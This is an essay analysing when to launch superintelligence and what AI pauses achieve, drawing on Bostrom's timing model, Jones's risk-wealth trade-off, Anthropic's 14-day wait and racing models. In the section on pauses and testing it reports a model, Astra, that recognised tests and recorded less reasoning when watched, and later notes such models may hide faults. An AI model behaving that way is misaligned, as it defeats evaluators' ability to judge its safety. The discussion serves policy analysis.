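### How long to wait

The table gives the best delays in the basic model from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Progress means the share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year.

| Progress per year | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
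| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31, a slip that a commenter found by running the model again.

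Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. If progress is fast, the risk is soon low, and if it is slow, waiting achieves little while people die. In the model, how far the risk should fall before launch depends only on the speed of progress, and the starting risk affects only how long that takes. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 19%, and if it falls by 50% a year, when it reaches 3%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone, because waiting for a lower risk would use up too many of the 40 years.

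In the model, a year of life a thousand years from now also counts as much as next year. Bostrom tests several other assumptions, shown here for progress of 10% a year.

| How people value the years | Risk above which never launching beats launching now | Best delay if risk is 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
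| Discounted, but life after launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As above, with diminishing returns to more life | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 expected years count as only 33, and 40 expected years count as 18. A safe launch then offers less than twice what people have now, instead of 35 times as much, and the 97% threshold falls to 44%. If life after the launch is better, the threshold rises again. This can even reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people don't like to wait for a much better life.

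To model diminishing returns, Bostrom draws on studies of how people trade off different lengths of life. In the version above, a life ten times as long is worth about 5.5 times as much. Diminishing returns change the delays less than the thresholds, because when risk falls by 10% a year, a decade of waiting removes most of it, however much people value the distant future.

### If medicine advances anyway

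Medicine might overcome ageing without superintelligence. If new drugs gave the average person 200 more years, the highest risk at which launching it is worthwhile would fall from 97% to 86%. When the risk is low, the yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting would drop from about 2.4 percentage points to 0.4.

Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait, even before it arrived, if people knew it was coming. If everyone knew that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a fifty-year wait for safer AI would carry about the same risk of dying first as a wait of less than ten years does today. Near-superintelligent AI might help to find drugs that slow ageing, but Bostrom expects clinical trials and worldwide distribution to take a long time.

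A commenter complains that the paper works out what would follow from cheap life extension but never estimates how likely it is. The complaint is fair, because the argument for haste rests mainly on the assumption that people will otherwise die at the usual ages. Other commenters mention cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If cryonics had a 20% chance of working for everyone who died during a delay, the expected loss from each of those deaths would be a fifth smaller. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up.

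### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research will probably speed up once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help with their work. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and hope that the lessons carry over.

Bostrom represents this with a burst of progress after the system becomes available. The remaining risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for almost four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. Researchers remove nearly half of the risk in the first sixteen months and less than a quarter of what is left in the next five years. If the system were ready today, the best pause would be about four months for a starting risk of 5%, sixteen months for 20% or 50%, and just over six years for 80%.

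The same assumption gives a reason to build the system sooner. Suppose the system would normally be ready in five years, the risk is 20%, and researchers can reduce it by only 5% a year until then. A planner who controlled the schedule would have the system ready today, study it for sixteen months, and launch it 3.7 years ahead of the original date. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards a capable system, then being ready to pause before deploying it fully.

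This advice depends on the burst of progress happening. Bostrom gives good reasons to expect one, but the 70% and 25% are assumptions. If having the real system helped researchers only slightly, there would be much less reason to rush towards it. The model also assumes that somebody can choose the launch date, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Waiting can be useful even if it doesn't make the system safer, because tests may show whether to launch it. In another version of the model, nobody knows whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and riskier systems are more likely to fail each test. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Testing therefore helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to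 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly.

### The young, the old and the worse off

People of different ages have conflicting interests, which an average death rate obscures. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low yearly risk of death that superintelligence would supposedly give to everyone. Waiting another year therefore doesn't reduce that person's chance of survival, and it is worthwhile whenever the launch carries any risk at all. For someone with a 10% chance of dying this year, a launch risk of 20% would have to fall by about eight percentage points within the year to make the same wait worthwhile.

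Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and can't wait as long. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, so on that view the best date for society as a whole is probably earlier too.

Having already lived a long time does not, by itself, seem to weaken old people's claim to more life. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug merely for having lived fewer years.

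A different view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. This favours a considerably later launch, because a launch could deprive the young of a normal lifespan and the old have little to gain from it. Bostrom suspects that the view mistakes the illness and loneliness of old age for a limit on the value of life. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

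People also care about their relatives. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for her sake, and Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. The prioritarian argument for speed works only if poor people would get the treatments. If the rich got them first and everyone shared the danger, giving priority to the worse off would be a reason to wait.

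### Wealth in exchange for risk

Delay could also cost people money. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop. In the simple version of his model, which Markus Academy (2023) summarises, a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year raises consumption but adds to the chance of extinction, and the planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the well-being of the survivors.

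Suppose that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, and that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. After T years of using AI, the planner's score is

e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T).

The score is highest at T = 40. By then there is a 33% chance that everyone has died, and if they haven't, people are about 55 times as rich. The Digital Speaker's *AI: The Double-Edged Sword of Progress* reports the same trade-off from Jones's work, a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for a fifty-fold rise in income.

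The result depends heavily on how much people enjoy extra wealth. If each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with incomes up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%.

Bostrom notes that when AI also reduces mortality in Jones's model, people should tolerate far more risk. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra dollars, and if AI would double a person's remaining years, that person gains years on average at any risk below 50%.

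The simple model assumes that people can stop using AI whenever they like, keep the wealth, and face no further danger from AI. It also excludes the possibility of making AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding growth from other sources and a pause during which safety improves. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code used to choose the length of the pause. The code selected the best option among nearby ones instead of among all of them. With the error corrected, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

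The rule for one more hour can go wrong in the same way. If the first month of a pause achieves nothing and the second halves the risk, someone who checks only whether the next hour of waiting is worthwhile will end the pause too early. Society can also spend money to reduce the risk from AI, and Jones's slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) list a later paper on how much it should spend.

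### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's calculation deliberately gives no weight to anyone who isn't alive yet, and this is its largest omission. In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but that it deserves some weight alongside others, and that studying each view separately makes a complicated question easier.

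A critic replies that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have bet everything on a slim chance of immortality, and there might be nobody here now if they had. The critic also points out that people alive today want their children to grow up and humanity to continue, and a sum of their own years of life leaves those wishes out. Another commenter doubts that these wishes are very strong, since people everywhere are having fewer children and governments spend little on preventing extinction. But people can care about future generations even if they care more about their own families.

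Even a little concern for future generations can delay the best launch date by years. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch falls from 19% to 6%. Near the best date for people alive now, waiting a few more years reduces their life expectancy relatively little and greatly improves the chances of everyone who might come later.

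If only humanity's long-term survival counts, the harm from waiting is a background risk to that survival of perhaps 0.1% a year, instead of a death rate of 0.75% or 2.5%. If the launch risk is 10% and a pause would lower it by 0.3 percentage points a year, the pause harms people alive today more than it helps them, but it improves humanity's chances of a long future.

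## What a pause in AI development buys

A pause can delay AI, make it safer, or both. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. But Anthropic also moved staff to security work during the pause and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If a few of those issues would have let someone steal a dangerous model, the pause may have lowered the risk a good deal while hardly delaying dangerous capabilities.

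The length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it delays AI or how much safer it makes AI.

### What people could do with the time

People have been calling for a pause since at least 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because models couldn't yet deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he has in mind for that time, including running AI companies more carefully, testing models for longer and working out what happens inside them.

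How much a pause helps depends on whether a fix for one model carries over to the next. If each generation has new faults, researchers who spend a year fixing the current one may have to start again when the next arrives.

A pause also gives outsiders time to check a model before its developer goes further. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Astra could tell that it was in a test about half the time, so its good behaviour there was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't judge whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The extra security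 may have lowered the risk, but the extra tests could have lowered it only if OpenAI had been prepared to stop the release over an unclear result.

Better security makes later pauses more useful, because a company can't hold back a model that someone has already stolen. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder, and is moving more than 100 additional employees into safety and security work.

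Governments could use the time to negotiate. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then push hard for an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. Ord expects agreement to get easier as more capable systems make the danger visible, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview. If Ord is right, a pause of a few months would help diplomats more once the danger is obvious than it would now.

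### How a pause can backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Companies might focus on meeting formal requirements instead of reducing risk. Work might move to covert projects, or from civilian laboratories to military ones if the rules exempt national security. Even a pause that everyone respected could cause a recession, or require an enforcement system that pushes governments towards totalitarianism. A pause would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced. The campaign could radicalise some of its supporters and unite the AI companies against safety researchers.

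A commenter under the paper calls most of this list strawmen. The commenter says that cheating and military exemptions are ways of failing to get a pause, and that they don't show that going faster would be safer. That is true, but nobody can guarantee that an attempt at a pause will succeed. Suppose a well-run pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and a botched one would raise it to 25%. Trying for a pause then lowers the risk only if the chance of a well-run one is more than a third.

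The commenter's argument about totalitarianism is stronger. Governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global tyranny, and large data centres are currently no harder to control. This argument holds as long as dangerous AI needs large data centres.

One of Bostrom's more technical worries is an overhang. If companies stop training large models while chipmakers and researchers carry on, better chips and ideas pile up until the pause ends. Suppose that a share c of normal progress continues during a pause of D years. The lasting delay is then

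D × (1 − c).

If half of normal progress continues, a two-year pause delays AI by one year. On Lifland's estimate, c is about 94% for Anthropic's six weeks. Catching up could itself be dangerous. If the effective computing power available for training quadrupled every year, a two-year pause that stopped only training could end in a sixteen-fold jump, leaving people with no experience of the systems in between. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on ordinary home computers, where nobody can govern them.

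The commenter replies that a real pause would stop progress in chips and algorithms too. That would remove the overhang, but it would be a much larger undertaking, since inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can detect research on algorithms. A limit on the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which Lifland prefers to blocking individual models, would restrain algorithmic progress to some extent, because researchers need computers to test their ideas.

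A pause might also end unusually good conditions for building AI safely, if today's leading developers are more careful than those who would overtake them. Suppose the risk is 20% if the leaders build AI now, 15% if they build it after a pause, and 35% if less careful developers overtake them and build it instead. The pause lowers the overall risk only if the chance of the leaders being overtaken is below 25%.

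Bostrom fears that people would find an early pause pointless and refuse a later one that could have helped. If a pause averts a disaster, the public sees no disaster, just as it would if there had never been any danger. Warnings have the same problem. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz expects that if 2027 passes quietly, some people will call those who warned about it discredited.

For now, American opinion strongly favours slowing down. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites figures showing that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development. These figures can't show how people would feel two years into a pause that had brought no benefit they could see.

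### If the pause never ends

Bostrom also worries that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban. The people in charge of launching superintelligence might lose their nerve each time the date came, like someone who has decided to swim but keeps hesitating at the edge of the cold water. Even if they didn't, the decision might always fall to people who were neither old nor ill and had good reasons of their own to wait a few more decades.

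In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) writes that a very long stop is unlikely, because people won't forget about something so valuable. Grace compares worrying about one to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again. Grace also thinks stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much.

The value of a pause depends on whose lives count. By Bostrom's figures, a permanent ban would deprive each person alive now of 1,360 years of life, nearly as many as extinction would. If a pause cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%, a 6% chance of its becoming permanent would cancel the whole benefit to people alive now, even without counting those who die during the pause. If humanity's long-term future is what counts, a fifty-year pause does little harm by itself, and Grace's ranking looks right as long as the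 pause ends.

Wiblin reports that Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause ends automatically on a set date, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides to end it. People who share Bostrom's worry should want the automatic restart, but it is the worse arrangement if the date arrives and the AI still isn't safe.

Longer pauses tend to have larger side effects. A leading developer can pause alone by using up its lead. This needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but carries a greater risk of bureaucracy and military secrecy. A worldwide ban could last longest, but it is also the most likely to become permanent because AI development could not continue anywhere else.

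### Why a month may be worth more later

In Bostrom's example of a burst of safety progress, a month of research removes about 9.5% of the remaining risk if it comes just after developers have a capable system to test, compared with about 0.4% if it comes before. About the same number of people die during the wait in either case. The rates are guesses, but Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests, for the same reason, that late research is worth more than early research.

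Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks AI developers should probably slow down now. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says they should do so until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees a material risk of an AI takeover within six to 18 months.

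Christiano explains his reasoning most clearly in an interview that *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. He gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He worries that if a company built very powerful AI and then held it back for safety reasons, the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's advice to reach a capable system quickly and then pause. An even chance of theft on the first day would halve the expected benefit of the pause, without counting what the thieves might do with the system.

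Christiano can accept that late months are worth more, because he wants an early slowdown partly to gain the ability to use them. If the risk is 20%, a four-month pause at Bostrom's fastest rate would lower it by about 6.6 percentage points. Any measure today that made such a pause ten percentage points more likely would lower the expected risk by about 0.66 points, almost eight times what a month of ordinary safety research achieves at 5% a year. Many people inside the companies seem to want the same ability. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI developers signed a call for the ability to control the pace of development, which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed.

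Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between him and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagree most about whether AI systems could speed up AI research enormously without more chips, by making better use of existing ones. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040, so a pause now would probably come many years before the months when it could do the most good. A line quoted above the transcript adds a political reason to wait: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

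Even a 10–20% chance of a danger this large is enough to justify inexpensive preparations. Patel reports that both think the world needs a sensible plan. The disagreement matters more for a long, expensive pause, which is much easier to defend at 50% than at 15%.

Waiting for the best moment to pause also requires someone to recognise it. Christiano calls it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away. If nobody can tell, developers who plan to pause at the last minute may pause too late, and an early pause would help guard against that.

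### Fourteen days or many years

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The November essay proposes a law requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. In the meantime, Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

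Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation grossly inadequate. If AI that nobody can stop is six more generations away, and nothing else advances during the waits, humanity gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström would normally be grateful for three more months of life, but points out that Amodei has other options, including giving up the project. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop.

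So Häggström thinks later extinction is better than sooner but still rejects the offer, because a much better one is available. The same post also contains a stronger principle, which is the deciding claim if taken literally: anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome or, preferably, avoid it.

Lifland's model gives shorter delays. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, AI research would become fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement in the models from January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are all medians of wide ranges. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice, but thinks that making the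 risk very small will take many years. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so a slowdown of that length would probably need an international agreement.

Amodei speaks of a year or two and Lifland of many years partly because Amodei's target is to "greatly reduce" the risk, while Lifland's is to make it "very small". Suppose the risk is 20% and researchers can halve it every year. One year greatly reduces it, to 10%, but reaching 1% takes more than four years. If researchers can remove only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, halving it takes six and a half years and reaching 1% takes 28. Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but even at the faster pace that would take longer than the extra year or two.

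Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. The fear that authoritarian states will build AI first is a reason not to pause alone, but it is a weak objection to a pause that includes them. Amodei's other reasons against a pause are the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that belief.

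### What fourteen days would have to achieve

About 2.4 million people, or 0.029% of the world's population, die every 14 days. If a safe superintelligence would have saved them, a 14-day delay has to lower the chance of everyone dying by roughly 0.03 percentage points to make up for their deaths. The rule for one more hour of waiting gives more exact figures.

| Risk from launching at once | Actual death rate, 1,400 years of life after a safe launch | Bostrom's death rate, 1,400 years | Bostrom's death rate, 60 years |
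|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.026 points | 0.092 points | 0.031 points |
| 20% | 0.020 | 0.074 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 0.012 | 0.045 | None |

When the risk is low, a two-week pause must cut it by between 0.03 and 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive now. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival and puts the background risk at 0.1% a year, a cut of 0.004 percentage points is enough.

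Whether two weeks of work can do this depends mainly on how much risk remains. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they remove about 0.4% of it in 14 days. Starting from 20%, that is 0.08 points, just enough even at Bostrom's death rate. Starting from 1%, it is 0.004 points, far too little to make the wait worthwhile for people now alive. To justify the wait at a 1% risk, researchers would have to halve the risk every year, or cut it even faster if we use Bostrom's death rate. People who think AI is already nearly safe can therefore consistently object to even a two-week delay, while people who put the risk at 20% should readily accept one.

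These figures assume that the rule delays superintelligence by 14 days in total, which is close to Lifland's estimate for the automation of AI research. If Häggström's figure of 84 days is right, the required cut is six times as large, but researchers also have six times as long to make it.

Anthropic's two-week wait might achieve more than two ordinary weeks of research. Safety, alignment and security work are exempt, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* explains, so safety researchers can use the newest model during the wait while colleagues working on its successor can't. But if the capabilities teams spend the time preparing experiments to run afterwards, and the safety teams do what they would have done anyway, the wait adds little beyond a two-week delay.

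Researchers can measure how many faults the wait helps them catch, but they can't directly measure a 0.03 percentage point fall in risk. Even if people could launch superintelligence repeatedly, they would need more than ten million launches with the wait, and as many without it, to tell a 20% failure rate from a 19.97% one. If a model has a 1% chance of containing a catastrophic fault, cutting the risk by 0.03 points means finding and fixing about 3% of the catastrophic faults that would otherwise have slipped through.

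One team could plant serious faults in a set of models, and a second team, not knowing what they were, could look for them with and without the extra 14 days. If the extra time let the second team find another 10% of the faults, and it could repair them, the wait would look well worth it. If the team found no more, the case for waiting would be much weaker. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, though, and a model that recognises tests, as Astra did, may hide its faults.

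Evaluators could also judge the wait by recording how often something found during it led Anthropic to retrain a model or hold it back for longer. If that never happened over several generations of models, the wait would probably be doing little more than delaying releases.

Outsiders would also need to know that the wait was real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the delayed training run, and that the company decides where safety work ends and capabilities work begins. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check both if they have enough access. According to Mowshowitz, the companies aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

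## Holding back when a rival may go ahead

A developer that pauses delays superintelligence only if nobody else builds it in the meantime. According to Lincoln Square, Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that pausing was "an impossible endeavor" because China isn't pausing. He also said that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. People who argue this way can agree that later extinction is better than sooner, but they think holding back gains very little time and lets somebody worse take the dangerous step.

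### A three-month lead

Suppose that a leading developer or country can build superintelligence now, with a probability p₁ of killing everyone. If it holds back, a rival builds superintelligence after a lead time D, with a probability p₂ of killing everyone. The average person has L years of ordinary life left, and a successful launch neither lengthens nor improves them. The expected years per person are then

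build now: (1 − p₁) × L

hold back: D + (1 − p₂) × (L − D).

If both launches carry the same risk p, holding back is better by p × D, because any disaster would come later. With a risk of 30% and a lead of three months, the gain is about 27 days per person.

Now let the rival be slightly more dangerous, with p₁ = 30%, p₂ = 31% and L = 40 years. The later date gains 0.31 × 0.25 ≈ 0.08 years per person, and the extra percentage point of risk loses 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 years. Holding back is worse by almost four months. The two choices are equally good when

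p₂ − p₁ = p₁ × D / (L − D),

which here is about 0.2 percentage points. The table gives the break-even difference for other leads and risks.

| Lead over the rival | Leader's risk 5% | 30% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.03 points | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 0.06 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 0.13 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 years | 0.7 | 4.3 | 11.4 |

The leader could also use its lead to work on safety, then build just before the rival does. If researchers remove a tenth of the risk each year, three months of work lowers a 30% risk to 29.2%, and the average person gains about 0.4 years compared with building at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a country that is well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the plan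 needs a government that cares about safety and a China that doesn't attack first.

### What the forty years leave out

Life extension is a reason to go ahead. If a safe launch would give people 1,400 more years, as Bostrom assumes, about one person in 500 would miss it by dying during the three-month wait. Holding back would lose about 1.6 years per person even if the two launches were equally dangerous, so the rival's launch would have to be about 0.1 percentage points safer to make up for the loss. These figures assume that the rival would share the medicine.

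Once future people are counted, a short delay hardly matters compared with which launch is safer. If a million years are at stake, a three-month delay makes up for a difference in risk of less than one in ten million. The leader should therefore go ahead if it is even slightly safer than its rival, and hold back if it is slightly more dangerous.

Who holds power afterwards also matters. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*, Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that China has the clearest path to a state that uses AI to watch and silence everyone. If each side's project carries a 30% risk of extinction, someone who expects life after the rival's success to be just 0.3% worse than life after their own side's has reason to go ahead despite the lost three months. If they expect it to be 10% worse, they should accept up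 to about seven extra percentage points of extinction risk from their own side.

This gives great weight to a political judgement. Amodei also warned that democratic governments could turn AI surveillance on their own citizens, which narrows the difference between the two possible winners. An official in Beijing who fears American domination can use the same reasoning to conclude that China must go ahead.

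In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to make those irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. So people who expect a more decisive victory should also worry more about losing control of what they build.

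### How competition lowers precautions

The calculations so far treat p₁ and p₂ as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race could raise both.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't mind which of them succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

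Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs ε more risk. The gain and the loss balance when

se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

If this is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

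If every team's capability is public, the leader's caution depends on its margin Δ over the second team. When the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake only by lowering its own safety level to s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the second team has no reason to overtake while s is below Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e. With a margin of 0.2 over a bitter enemy (e = 1), that level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

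The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Every case is safer when the teams are less hostile to each other. Knowing how far along rivals are makes things worse, because a team that finds it is only just ahead can't be careful without risking its lead. This complicates arms control, since inspectors who check that a country has stopped also learn how close behind it is. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

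In this very simple model, the teams race once, can't wait for research to make AI safer, and can't agree to stop. The model can't be used to estimate p₁ or p₂, but it gives a reason to distrust an argument that starts from 30% and 31%. Suppose the risks would have been 20% and 21% if the two sides had never started racing. Someone who compares only 30% with 31% will see a difference of one point, worth 0.4 years per person, and miss the ten points that the race has already added, worth four years.

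Companies face the same problem inside one country. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Three racing companies take 18 months to get through it, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the share of computing power that all three could spend on making AI more capable, the best pace for them would take 69 months and carry a risk of about 4%. Each company goes faster because it hopes to win the market and bears only part of the danger it creates. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down, but not as much.

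Amodei agrees that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but thinks it can also push its competitors to adopt better safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages competitors to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its standards. Whether Anthropic lowers the total risk depends on which effect is larger, which is hard to judge because nobody can see how fast the other companies would have moved without it.

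### Whose launch is safer?

Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, p₁ and p₂ could differ by far more than 0.2 percentage points. A careful developer with a 10% risk of disaster should not let a reckless one with a 40% risk go first just to gain three months.

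But nobody can measure either number. Suppose you think a rival is equally likely to be five points safer than your side or five points more dangerous. The average difference is zero, and holding back is better by 27 days if your own risk is 30%. If you instead think there is a 53% chance that the rival is more dangerous and a 47% chance that it is safer, the average difference is 0.3 points and going ahead is better. Most people trust their own side at least that much more than a rival. If two countries each believe that they are five points safer than the other, both will go ahead, even though at least one of them is wrong.

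Cruz said that the Chinese are setting no safety limits. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning it would pursue the goals people intend. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which several groups can each take a risky step alone, so the least cautious one decides for everybody. The group that goes first is therefore likely to have underestimated the danger.

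### Will the rival go ahead anyway?

If the leader holds back, the rival may hold back too. Let q be the chance that it goes ahead, and suppose that otherwise nobody builds superintelligence and everyone lives out their 40 years. Holding back is then better as long as

q < p₁L / (p₂(L − D)).

If the leader's launch carries a 30% risk, the rival's carries 31%, and the lead is three months, q has to be below about 97%. So a 3% chance that the rival would also stop is enough to reverse the earlier result. If the rival's launch is twice as dangerous as the leader's, at 60%, that chance has to be 50%. Someone who expects 1,400 years from a safe launch would not be satisfied if both sides stopped for good, and would want them to use the time to make a launch safer.

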